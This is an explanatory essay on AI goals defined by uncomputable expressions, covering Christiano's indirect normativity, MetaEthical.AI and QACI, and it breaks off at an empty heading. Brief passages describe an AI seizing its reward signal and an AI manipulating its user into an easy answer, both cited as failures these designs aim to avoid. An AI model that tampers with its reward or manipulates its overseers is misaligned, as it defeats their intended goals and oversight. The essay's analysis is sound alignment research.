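# Building an AI that pursues a goal defined by an uncomputable expression

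## Goals that can be written down but not evaluated

A value definition is a mathematical expression whose output a designer wants an AI to make as high as possible. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have written value definitions that no machine could ever evaluate. Such an expression has an exact output, but finding it would take more computation than the universe could supply, or is impossible in principle. The main example is Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which bases its value definition on what a hypothetical person with unlimited computing power would decide after long thought. An AI with such a goal would have to act on its beliefs about the output because it could never calculate it.

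Counting primes is a simpler example of the same problem. Let N be 2^(2^100), a number with about 3.8 × 10^29 decimal digits. The number of primes below N has one exact value, but nobody will ever compute it. According to *Deterministic methods to find primes* (Polymath, 2010), a paper by an online collaboration of mathematicians, the fastest exact methods take a number of steps that grows roughly as the square root of N. For this N, the number of steps would have about 1.9 × 10^29 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

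Mathematicians can nonetheless estimate the count closely. By the prime number theorem, the density of primes near N is about 1 in ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln N is 2^100 × ln 2, so about one number in 8.8 × 10^29 is prime. Dividing N by ln N gives an estimate of the count that is off by about one part in 10^30.

Polymath found a way to determine whether the count is odd or even slightly faster than by counting, using a link between primes and the number of divisors that integers have. But the proof covers only short stretches of numbers, and the method lowers the exponent 1/2 in the running time only slightly, which is no help at this size. Nobody knows a feasible shortcut or an argument that favours odd over even, so a sensible reasoner would start at 50 per cent and stay there.

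A modest reasoner can therefore determine one feature of the number, the density, but can only guess at another feature of the same number, the parity. The prospects for a value definition depend on which of the two its output resembles. Some verdicts of a hypothetical reflective person resemble the density. We can be confident, without simulating anyone's neurons, that most people, after reflection, would rate the extinction of all life very low. A narrow choice between two decent futures might depend on details as fine as the parity. A single definition could easily produce both kinds of verdict.

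### Pursuing a number without computing it

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome would be if it took the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w), summed over the possible outcomes w.

An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action a for which this sum is largest. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that to apply this rule, somebody still has to specify which actions count as available and what "would happen" after each.

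If the agent cannot work out U even for an outcome that it knows in full, it can average once more, over the values that U might have:

E[U | a] = Σ u · P(U = u | a), summed over the possible values u.

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. The left button yields a utility of 1 if the count of primes below N is odd and 0 if it is even, while the right button yields 0.6 whatever the count. The left button has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent presses the right one. If the left button instead yields 1 when fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers below N are prime, the agent presses left, because the prime number theorem makes that condition almost certain to hold. The agent makes both choices without evaluating the count. Pursuing the output of an expression means choosing in this way, based on an estimate of the output and of how it depends on the choice.

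A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize a reward signal that reaches it from outside, and a capable one might find it easiest to seize the signal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of advanced AI, sets such agents aside for that reason, in favor of agents whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs. A goal defined by an uncomputable expression belongs with the second design, because the AI receives no reward signal that it could tamper with.

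The 50 per cent in the button example reflects logical uncertainty rather than doubt about the physical world. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that it has not worked out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is inside may be unsure which chute the ball will come out of, and standard probability theory handles that doubt well. Someone with the full blueprint may still be unsure, because tracing the ball through the machine is too much work. Standard probability theory cannot represent this logical uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of each hypothesis. Such a reasoner would give "the count is odd" a probability of 0 or 1. Logical induction, a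 method from 2016, is one attempt to handle logical uncertainty.

### Four kinds of expression

Computing the prime count is infeasible only because it would take too many computing resources. A program exists that would print the right answer and stop. Other expressions could not be evaluated with any amount of hardware.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, is a famous example of a quantity that can be defined but not computed. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, since a few lines of code will print them, while the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the standard proof that no program computes this quantity for every string. If one did, a second program could call it on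 one string after another until it found a string with a complexity of at least a million bits, and print that string. But the second program needs only a fixed set of instructions and about 20 bits to express "one million". It would be shorter than a million bits and yet print a string that no program that short can produce, so the first program cannot exist.

A program can still approximate the complexity from above. It runs every program up to roughly the length of the string for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string, then raises t and repeats. The estimates never rise, and because they are whole numbers they cannot fall forever, so they eventually reach the true value, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) sets out. Functions that a program can approximate by guesses that eventually settle on the right answer are called limit-computable. Vitányi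 shows that no procedure can decide in general whether the current estimate is the last one, since such a procedure would let us compute the complexity. Whatever time budget we set, infinitely many strings will still have estimates that are too high. We also can't confirm an estimate by approaching the true value from below, because no computable series of estimates does so.

The universal prior can also be written down but not computed exactly. This probability distribution gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs produce. Each program of length l bits contributes 2^(−l) to the weight of its output, so one extra bit halves the contribution. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. It is appealing because the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is generally the right one. Computing a weight exactly would require knowing which programs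 eventually finish. Running the programs for longer can raise the estimated weight but never lower it. Such a prior is useful for defining values because it offers a formal way to say "the most plausible model of this brain, given these recordings".

Other expressions depend directly on halting, such as "1 if this program halts, otherwise 0". Alan Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. If some program could always decide correctly, one could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will halt, and then does the opposite. Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth ‘Busiest Beaver’* puts Turing's result in its modern context.

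Strictly, this too is limit-computable: guess 0 while the program runs, and switch to 1 if it stops. The guess changes at most once. What the agent has in the meantime is much poorer, however. An unfinished search for the shortest program leaves it with a true upper bound on the complexity, whereas a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never. (Some questions are harder again. For "does this program halt on every possible input?", no method of successive guesses settles on the right answer for all programs.)

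Even a simple program can cause this difficulty. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a 25-state Turing machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, and a state is roughly one row in its table of instructions. A goal that assigns a score of 1 if this machine halts therefore depends on a famous open problem. The same paper establishes which five-state machines halt and finds serious candidates for open problems among machines with only six states.

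Such expressions appear in arguments about utility. In *does the utility function halt*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one comment imagines numbering the possible universes and assigning $1 to each universe whose number describes a halting machine, and $0 to the rest. One reply is that a lookup table would work if the universe has only finitely many possible states. The correction to this is that the preferences may involve probabilities that no program can compute, in which case no program could produce the table's entries either. The reply holds for payoffs of $1 and $0, because "uncomputable" describes whole families of questions. For any single program, either "print 0" or "print 1" correctly answers whether it halts. But somebody would still have to know which of the two to write, and which entries to put in the table.

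The last kind of expression has a value that the agent's own axioms cannot settle. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a 7,910-state machine for which ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, can prove neither that it halts nor that it runs forever, provided that a somewhat stronger theory is consistent. The obvious design, which derives every theorem of ZFC in turn and halts at a contradiction, takes a huge number of states, so they needed a cleverer one. Later machines are much smaller. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, cannot prove the maximum number of steps that a 748-state machine can run before halting, and it lists a not yet verified claim for 432 states.

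For any of these machines, the expression "1 if this machine halts, otherwise 0" equals 0. If the machine halted, the record of its run would give a proof in ZFC that it halts, and no such proof exists. An agent that reasons only from ZFC can never prove that the value is 0. The agent could settle some of these cases by adopting stronger axioms, but any consistent set of axioms that a program can list will leave others open. bbchallenge's *Logical independence*, a running record kept by a community of amateur and professional researchers, includes a 493-state machine from February 2026 whose halting can't be settled even in a theory much stronger than ZFC.

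People who discuss AI goals often call all of these "uncomputable", especially those that are merely infeasible, but the difference matters to an agent that has to act. If its goal is infeasible, the agent knows that a long enough calculation would give the answer, and more hardware brings it at least slightly closer. An agent whose goal is a Kolmogorov complexity may never act if it plans to finish the calculation first, because it cannot in general tell that it has finished. A goal about halting might resolve to 1 tomorrow with complete certainty, but establishing a 0 requires a proof that may not exist. Where the axioms don't settle the question, searching further for a proof is wasted effort, and the agent's confidence has to rest on which additional axioms it is prepared to trust. The agent can still assign a probability in all these cases and choose by it. *An Orthodox Case Against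 Utility Functions* describes and rejects a view it calls "reductive utility", which holds that utilities attach to complete physical configurations of the universe and that the function assigning them should be computable. On that view, only the infeasible expressions could be proper utility functions.

### Why anyone would want such a goal

The obvious alternative is to list what matters and program the list in, but few people who have tried to write the list believe it is complete. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, calls coding values directly very challenging and warns that mistakes could have strongly negative consequences. Even a goal with no moral content is hard to specify. Soares and Fallenstein consider an AI that should produce as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" defined by its atomic structure. If the AI's model of the world turns out to be written in terms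 of quantum physics, with nothing labelled as an atom, the definition doesn't match anything in the model. "Flourishing humans" is much further from physics than diamond is. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano says that a utility function can probably describe his preferences, but he doubts that it has a simple specification and says that if it has one, he certainly does not know it.

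Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, without specifying what that judgment would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The strategy appeals to designers because they can write down a goal without first finishing moral philosophy. It also makes the resulting expressions hard to evaluate, because the reflection has to be long and well-informed enough to be trusted, and each improvement in that respect puts its conclusion further beyond what a real machine could compute. Christiano did not regard his own version as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his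 knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

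## Christiano's 2012 definition: a hypothetical person with unlimited computation

Christiano published the definition on his blog in April 2012, having written most of it as a visitor at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The basic idea is to model a particular person's brain, place the model in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopt whatever values the model eventually decides on. He argued that people facing a possible catastrophe should focus on avoiding it and delegate the philosophy to someone on a more relaxed schedule. The person in the definition can have such a schedule because nobody needs to run the simulation, and the AI only has to form beliefs about how it would end.

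H is a mathematical model of that person's brain, which the definition identifies from recordings. T is the computing environment that H works in. U is the number between 0 and 1 that their interaction eventually produces. The formulas below reconstruct the proposal from Christiano's descriptions and are not his own notation.

### From brain recordings to H

Suppose researchers record what reaches a volunteer's brain and how the brain responds. They end up with a long list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs y₁, …, yₙ. Nobody has to explain how the brain works, because the definition refers to the simplest model consistent with this behaviour:

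H = the shortest program M for which M(x₁, …, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

M receives all the inputs up to the i-th because a brain's response depends on what has happened to it before. M must be short because otherwise a program could match the data perfectly by storing every recorded answer and printing zeros from then on. Such a program would be enormous. Once the recordings are long enough, a program that captures how the brain behaves should be shorter, and it also predicts responses in situations that nobody recorded.

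Real measurements contain noise, and a program that had to reproduce the noise exactly would be needlessly long. The standard remedy is to let M assign probabilities to the outputs, and to choose the M that minimizes

|M| + log₂(1 / P_M(D)),

where |M| is the program's length in bits and P_M(D) is the probability it gives to the recorded data. This picks the single most probable model under the universal prior. Suppose one model gives each of a trillion measurements 1 per cent more probability than its rival does. Its second term is then lower by about 14 billion bits, so it wins even if its program is a billion bits longer. With enough data, the rule favours detailed models over crude ones.

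Some critics worry that a slightly wrong simulation of a person would soon stop behaving like that person. Christiano thought this fragility made a person easier to specify, because if small errors lead to bad predictions, the recordings will quickly rule out the faulty models. That is a good answer for errors that affect predictions of the recordings, but a flaw that appears only after centuries of simulated thought would not show up there, and only the preference for short programs would count against it.

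The search for H is the first uncomputable step. To know that M is the shortest program that fits, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may still be running. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the best candidate found so far eventually stops changing, but there is no general test for when this has happened.

A designer could avoid this by admitting only candidates that are shorter than L bits and answer each input within t steps. There are fewer than 2^L such programs, so the search needs at most about 2^L × n × t steps, which is finite but absurdly large for a model of a brain. Christiano later described his 2012 aim as giving some code that would produce the utility value if you ran it for a very, very long time. Taken literally, this describes an infeasible expression, so the search would need such limits.

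*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The comparison fits a version with limited computation. Without limits, U is even harder to compute, because a program that counts those primes would eventually stop.

The essay's main objection to H is that modelling decisions are also ethical decisions. Hunger, for example, could be left out of the model because it makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, or kept in because the capacity to go hungry is part of what lets people feel empathy. According to the essay, the final verdict would probably depend strongly on many choices like this, especially after hundreds of subjective years.

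Searching for the shortest program spares the designer some of these decisions. The designer doesn't have to decide whether H should include hunger, because a program that fits recordings of a hungry person has to reproduce the effects of hunger. But when H is placed in T, the designer has to decide what signals to supply in place of those from a stomach. Someone who never feels hungry again may reason differently from someone who gets hungry every few hours, and the recordings don't determine which of the two the designer should consult.

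### What the person does in T

The interaction runs in rounds. In round k the person sees oₖ and types aₖ, and T responds:

aₖ = H(o₁, …, oₖ), oₖ₊₁ = T(a₁, …, aₖ).

Here oₖ is everything the person senses, including the screen, the room and the state of their own body. The interaction ends when the person submits a final answer. They can also submit a program or hand the work to successors they have built, in which case U is the number that the program or successors eventually return.

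T is only the input-output behaviour of an ideal computer running a simple program. It could be defined using a Turing machine with an input tape, or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory. T has no aims and explains nothing, so it would not alter the person's mind to make something easier to explain, as one reader of the post feared. The reader also feared that an idealized computer might create minds in the course of its thinking, but T contains a mind only if the person, or something the person built, runs a program that contains one.

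The unlimited computing power gives the person far more to work with than someone left alone with a hard question would have. They would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings. They could then create colleagues by emulating themselves or other people, or by simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from those. The community could run any experiment it knew how to write as a program, and could think for as long as it liked before anyone submitted an answer.

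In many summaries, including the one in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the person produces a utility function, which would score each possible world. In Christiano's version, the output is a single number, and the people in T can simulate the AI before choosing the number.

### Computations that never end

If the person runs a program that loops forever, T never responds. The person does not sit waiting at a frozen screen, because the next round never comes and there is nothing further for them to experience. No final answer arrives either, so the definition needs a rule for this case. The simplest rule is a fixed default, for which 0 will serve as an example:

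U = the number submitted, if one is ever submitted; otherwise 0.

Uncomputability enters a second time here, because evaluating U now involves finding out whether a process halts. The whole expression is still limit-computable if H is the shortest program that fits exactly. At stage t, we take the best candidate for H found so far, let it interact with T for t steps, and guess the number it has submitted, or 0 if there is none. Once the candidate stops changing, the guess can change only once more.

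The default also covers a candidate that matches every recording but never responds to some input outside them. Admitting only programs that respond to every possible input would exclude such candidates, but it would make the definition even harder to compute, since no method of successive guesses can determine for all programs whether they meet that condition.

The default need not distort the agent's choices while it remains uncertain. If p is the probability that no answer ever comes, then

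E[U | a] = (1 − p) · E[U | a, an answer comes] + p · 0.

Suppose two actions would score 0.9 and 0.4 if the computation returns an answer, and the probability p that it doesn't is 0.1 for both. Their expected scores are 0.81 and 0.36, so their order is unchanged, though it could change if p differed between the actions. If the agent became certain that the computation hangs, every action would score 0 and the goal would give it no reason to prefer any of them. Christiano wrote that a person who accidentally hung the terminal could bring about catastrophe, and that the design should make such an accident as unlikely as possible.

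When a program freezes on an ordinary computer, people stop it once it has taken too long, without first proving that it is in an infinite loop. T could do the same by default, stopping any program that would run for more than, say, a million years. That would prevent most accidents while the person was still learning to use the system. If there were a limit on the interaction as a whole, and limits on the search for H, U would become computable in principle, because somebody with enough hardware could run the process until it finished or reached the limit.

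But the proposal is meant to let the person run arbitrarily expensive programs, and any fixed limit would prevent that. T also cannot stop only the endless loops, because Turing's argument rules out a general test for them. Christiano warned that a complete safety net would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference.

A large enough limit on computation seems to sacrifice less than the contrast between "limited" and "unlimited" suggests, and large limits are easy to write down. For example, 2^(2^100) steps would be enough to search through every program of up to a billion bits, with a generous allowance of time for each. A limit that large would hardly ever interfere with a calculation that anyone can now describe. It would still rule out open-ended searches, where nobody knows in advance how long the program needs, and people who had been thinking in T for a very long time might have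 uses for those searches that we can't foresee.

One reader proposed keeping the limit and adding a halting oracle to T, an imaginary instruction that correctly reports, in one step, whether a given program halts. Besides detecting loops, the person could use it to get the results of very long calculations. To learn the first digit of a calculation's binary output, the person writes a program that runs the calculation, halts if the digit is 1 and loops forever if it is 0, then asks the oracle whether the program halts, without running it. If the calculation finishes, a million such questions yield a million digits, however long the calculation would have taken. The reader admitted that an oracle would make the AI's goal harder to reason about, but thought the added difficulty was small compared with the existing difficulty.

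The suggestion works well if the limit stays. The person can then consult the oracle only a finite number of times, and a computer can approximate each answer by running the program in question for longer and longer, so the definition remains limit-computable. Without the limit it would not, in general, because programs that call the oracle can loop forever. The oracle cannot detect those loops, since Turing's argument also applies to programs that call it.

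### Whether the person would reach a good answer

When Christiano announced the post, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He thought the advantage of a precise definition was that it allows precise objections. He claimed only that the goal was the first precise one to meet a "not terrible" bar. A mediocre answer would meet that bar, so objections to the person's deliberation matter most if they imply that a terrible answer is likely.

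An early critic compared the person to a kidnap victim, locked in a box for life to work on one moral question. Such a prisoner might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of the prisoner's brain would react the same way. The designers couldn't simply delete boredom and resentment from the model. Entertainment might distract the person or change their values, and if the simulation stopped as soon as the person answered, they might think mainly about their approaching death.

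The reply was that the person would not be in solitary confinement, since they could make themselves comfortable and create company. This addresses the loneliness, but the person would have to create other people, organize them into a society that did useful work, and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. One critic called this far too hard for one person. Early decisions about the environment would also influence all later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions. Unlike any real founder of a society, the person could simulate a plan before adopting it, but they would have to judge the results alone until they had colleagues they trusted.

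Critics also expected the person to procrastinate. Someone with complete control over their surroundings might start with an attractive companion and end up doing nothing but enjoying themselves. Delay alone is harmless, because nobody outside is waiting for the simulation to finish. A person who wasted a thousand years and then thought carefully could give the same answer as one who started at once. Procrastination is harmful if the person never returns to the question, which triggers the default, or returns with different values.

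*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the proposal replaces "what is right and wrong?", which people have discussed for thousands of years, with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which nobody has useful intuitions. In Christiano's version the person decides when to stop reflecting, so the designer doesn't have to choose a number of years but does have to trust the person's judgment. The essay accepts that the person's moral views might stabilize in the long run. It compares the possible utility functions to a landscape in which the right one shines like a beacon, so a traveller who had stopped on a lower hill would notice it and move on. If moral reflection is like that, a bad start or an odd choice of person matters little. The essay considers this possible but too uncertain to stake the future of sentient life on, and nobody has watched a mind reflect for long enough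 to offer evidence either way.

The person would also soon realize that their situation was hypothetical, because real rooms do not contain infinitely powerful computers. They might well then change their views about the moral importance of hypothetical people, and would be reasoning from different values than the volunteer had. Years later, Christiano described a lesser concern about the 2012 definition: it relies on hypothetical people who are very unlike real people and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. He was more concerned about whether an AI could reason about such an abstract definition at all. A later proposal of his relies instead on people who live in the real world under their AI's protection.

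A conscientious person might also refuse to use some of T's power. Searching simulated worlds for one that resembles Earth would mean creating many others, some of them full of suffering. That suffering would look real to the person, though we may not mind what happens in a simulation that nobody runs. If they refused to search, they would need another source of colleagues, such as copies of themselves, who would share their blind spots.

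The choice of that first person would be controversial in any case. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls them a "philosopher-sovereign" and prefers coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to base an AI's goal on what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The person in T could consult simulations of many people, or even try to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal, but they would still decide whether to do so and whose views counted.

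Selfishness is a harder objection to answer, because it could lead to a terrible outcome even if the person reasons correctly. If the person's considered values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might arrange for the AI to favour them over the biological humans outside, for instance by spending the world's resources on running copies of the simulation. Although the recordings came from a biological person, the simulated version of that person may use "me" to refer to itself.

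Choosing an unusually altruistic volunteer would reduce the danger, as long as the altruism survived the reflection. The simulated person would also remember a biological life and might still care about the people in it. Christiano acknowledged a related risk in his later proposal, where people might favour whichever possible future they believed was their own. He thought many other definitions of values had a worse form of the problem, and that others seemed to avoid it only because they were very vague about what "values" means.

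## Two later definitions: values read from brains, and answers located in the world

Christiano's definition simulates a whole person, so T reflects the person's biases and self-interest as well as their judgment. June Ku, who designed a value definition called MetaEthical.AI, considers this a serious flaw. She points out that even the most virtuous people in history had moral blind spots that are obvious in hindsight, and she doubts that a simulated person would outgrow theirs under such strange conditions. She proposes working out how people reason about what to value and extrapolating only that reasoning.

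### Reading values from brains

Ku introduced the definition in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) as a program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The program takes a model of the world and a set of brain models, and returns a utility function for the AI. She assumed unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, lists variables and the rules by which some determine others, so one can work out what would have happened if a variable had been different.

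The brain models contain physical states and transitions, with nothing labelled as a belief or a desire. The program therefore searches for a decision algorithm, a formal structure with degrees of belief, preferences and a way of choosing, that the brain can count as implementing. A translation F has to turn each brain state into a state of the decision algorithm. The translation is acceptable only if letting the brain run and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. In a notation simpler than Ku's:

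F(next brain state after s) = next decision state after F(s), for every brain state s.

Many algorithms pass this test, including one that copies the brain neuron by neuron and explains nothing. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku's outline of the procedure, ranks them by how well they compress the brain's transitions, how coherent their probabilities are and how sensibly they choose means to their ends. The algorithm should also explain as much as possible, since otherwise a simple one that explains only when the person blinks might rank highest.

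These criteria can conflict. Someone who says they want to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke and misreport it, or may want to quit and act irrationally. The program's conclusion could depend on how it weighs simplicity against rationality. One critic observed that a being with perfect knowledge of the physics would have no use for either reading, because it could predict the next purchase from the neurons alone. The critic asked for whom the chosen algorithm was supposed to be the better explanation. Ku holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role. Her criteria define that role, so her view answers the critic only if they are the right criteria.

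Once the program has a decision algorithm, it works out what the person would value on reflection. Besides deciding what to do, people make higher-order decisions about what to value and how to decide. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made these higher-order decisions better, by its own standards. The program simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's higher-order standards, and if the person's values have not changed for unrelated reasons. Suppose in one continuation a woman stops eating meat because she notices that her indifference to animals contradicts one of her principles. That continuation would get more weight than one in which food poisoning put her off meat.

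At this stage each utility function is still expressed in one person's concepts. The program translates those concepts into the events they refer to, starting from sensory states and building up to things like "the cause of this and that sensation". It then combines everyone's utility functions using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into a single set. Ku compares the result to a center of gravity.

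A reader asked how the program could tell a distortion from a value, since people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste, and much of people's individuality might count as distortion. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that did not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. She does not think all agents share these standards, so reflection would not necessarily make everyone alike. The definition is clear, but it depends on people having higher-order standards definite enough to guide the simulation.

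Another reader suspected that they don't. On this view, competition for status strongly shapes people's moral opinions, and some people want to protect their opinions from further reflection. Ku answered that such wishes matter little unless the person's deeper standards endorse them. But if someone's deepest standard is loyalty to a creed, the program might extrapolate the creed.

The same reader liked Christiano's definition better in one respect, because it assumes less about metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and what could make them correct. The person in T can drop a theory of value after discovering that it is mistaken, whereas Ku's program applies her theory whether or not it is true. Ku accepted that this might make the definition brittle, and hoped that a later version could revise its own theory.

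### What code adds when nobody can run it

Ku told a reader that the only uncomputable step she knew of was calculating Kolmogorov complexity, which the program needs to judge compression. She thought a finite approximation could replace it. The rest should be computable, she wrote, though the computation required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". That is plausible if each brain model has finitely many states and each continuation has a finite length, because a program could then list "all possible continuations" given enough time.

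A finite approximation, however, can change the result. If it considers only programs of up to L bits and runs each for t steps, every choice of L and t gives a different value definition. Because the program selects one decision algorithm per brain, a small error can change which one it selects. Suppose two algorithms are equally good in other respects, and the shortest descriptions of the brain that use them have 9,000 and 9,200 bits. If the 9,000-bit description takes longer than t steps to run, the approximation may find only a 9,500-bit one for the first algorithm. It would then select the second algorithm and assign the person a different set of desires. A larger t would eventually correct the mistake, but, as with any search for a shortest program, there is no general way to tell when t is large enough.

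Ku gave several reasons for writing a full program that nobody can run. A programming language forces its user to define every term, a compiler catches some mistakes, and she had more experience with code than with mathematical notation. While writing, she often found that a component she had expected to be easy needed more philosophical work. Over time the gaps she found were only technical details, and eventually she found none.

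She also wrote automated tests, which covered about 42 per cent of the procedures. A procedure that no machine could apply to a human brain may still run on an invented brain with three states, and a wrong answer there reveals a mistake in the procedure. If a procedure has an uncomputable step, the programmer can still test the rest by replacing that step with a fixed value. Ku's tests exposed further bugs, most of them minor. But they mostly covered the easier procedures and simpler cases, so they are weak evidence about the parts where an error would be most likely.

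A reader found a more serious problem. The social welfare function ranked outcomes without giving them numerical scores, and the reader asked how the AI would choose between the middle of three outcomes and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. A ranking cannot settle this. If the three outcomes are worth 0, 0.9 and 1, the middle one is better than the gamble, and if they are worth 0, 0.1 and 1, the gamble is better, yet the order is the same. Ku agreed and planned to have the utility functions rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A test could have confirmed that the original procedure ranked outcomes as intended without revealing the mistake. But the reader could ask such a specific question because Ku had specified exactly what the function returned.

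### Locating an answer in the world

The definition in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* (2023) goes back to consulting a whole person, but one who stays in the ordinary world. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation.

The interval is a real period of time, perhaps a week. At its start, a computer generates a very large random file, the "question", and a user looks at it. The file contains noise, so the user has nothing to answer. If it had contained a readable request, the user would have worked on it and saved an answer in a recognizable form. The AI starts running only after the interval ends. Its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". If the AI instead asked the user directly, it could manipulate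 them into giving an answer that made its job easy. It can't manipulate them during an interval that ended before it started running.

To express this mathematically, Leake and Persson have to identify one file on one computer without describing the computer, the user or the laws of physics. They begin with every universe that a program could generate. The starting state of a universe is the input tape of a universal quantum Turing machine, an abstract quantum computer that can imitate any other. A universe whose tape, read as a binary number, equals N gets a weight proportional to 1/(N + 1)². A tape of n bits therefore has a weight of roughly 4^(−n), so universes with simple starting states get most of the total weight.

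Moments within a universe also get weights, proportional to 1/(n + 1)² after n steps. Leake explains in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* (2023) why the weights do not halve at each step. Halving would give a moment one billion steps in a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000,000), so for practical purposes it wouldn't exist. The 1/(n + 1)² rule gives it a weight of about 10^(−18).

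The next step is to find the question file, q, in one of these universes. The definition considers pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a complete state of the world, ω, into the file and everything else, which the formula calls τ. Program g puts a file and τ back together into a state of the world. A pair has located q if

f(ω) = (q, τ), and f(g(q′, τ)) = (q′, τ) for every file q′ of the same length as q.

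The second condition means g can write any other file in the same place and f will still find it there. A pair gets more weight if its programs are short and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original. So a pair that reads and writes one range of memory on the user's laptop should get far more weight than a pair that changes half of history to fit the new file.

Two further files, the observations μ₁ and μ₂, help single out our world. The AI's operators record μ₁ before the question exists and μ₂ afterwards, but before the launch. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and a language model, among other things. The question has to be in the future of μ₁, and μ₂ has to be in the future of the question more than the question is in the future of μ₂. The searches can share information, such as how to read a laptop's memory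 given the laws of physics, so a hypothesis's complexity is counted only once.

With q located, g writes the new question q′ in its place, and the definition searches the futures of that altered world for an answer. A reader of the post could not see why this involved cryptography. One reason is that an answer might be a short text padded with zeros, and strings like that turn up by chance all over a computer's memory. The user therefore puts a signature in front of the answer text π:

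Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π ∥ q′) ∥ π,

where ∥ joins two strings. The hash is a long string that depends on both the answer and the question, and it has to cost more to compute than f and g can afford. The signature also gives some protection against forged answers.

A function called EvalMath then reads the answer as a piece of mathematics. The result should be a scoring function u, which assigns each possible action a number between 0 and 1. The set of actions is finite, and in Leake's version the AI chooses just one, such as a single Linux command, and stops. The last step is to average:

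Score(a) = Σ w(h) · Σ P(u | h) · u(a), summed over hypotheses h and scoring functions u.

Each hypothesis h combines a universe, the locations of the three files and the information shared by the searches. Its weight w(h) is the product of the weights described above. P(u | h) is the share of the answers found under h that yield the scoring function u, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. The weights w(h) add up to far less than 1, which shrinks every action's score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. (Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule.)

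Leake hopes that harmless mistakes in locating the files will act as noise, which the correct locations will outweigh. Leake and Persson's rescaling, which keeps a hypothesis from losing weight merely because the user's answer is hard to find, makes this less certain. Suppose a hypothesis locates the question in random data that nobody reads, so changing the data prompts no answer. Some program f can still produce a signed answer by combining unrelated memory with a long constant stored in its own code. Such programs normally have a negligible weight, say 10^(−40) in total, but if no others remain, the rescaling raises their share to 1.

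These accidental answers would also favour some actions over others. A simple text takes fewer bits to store than a complicated one, so crude scoring functions, such as "1 for every action that begins with a zero", would be over-represented. An earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, lists a related possible failure, in which arbitrary details of how Turing machines encode their programs outweigh the user's judgment. The outcome then depends on how much of the total weight belongs to correct locations, which nobody has calculated.

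One week is not long enough to work out what an AI should do, so the user can return an expression that calls QACI again with a new question containing their notes. Another copy of the user, at the start of the same week, opens the file and continues the work. The user can also set up large networks of such calls, so that if one copy has an accident or returns nonsense, others can notice and carry on. Leake points out that this also gives the user a "mathematical oracle". The user can write an expression that nobody could evaluate and have its value appear in the next question.

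### Which parts of QACI a machine could approximate

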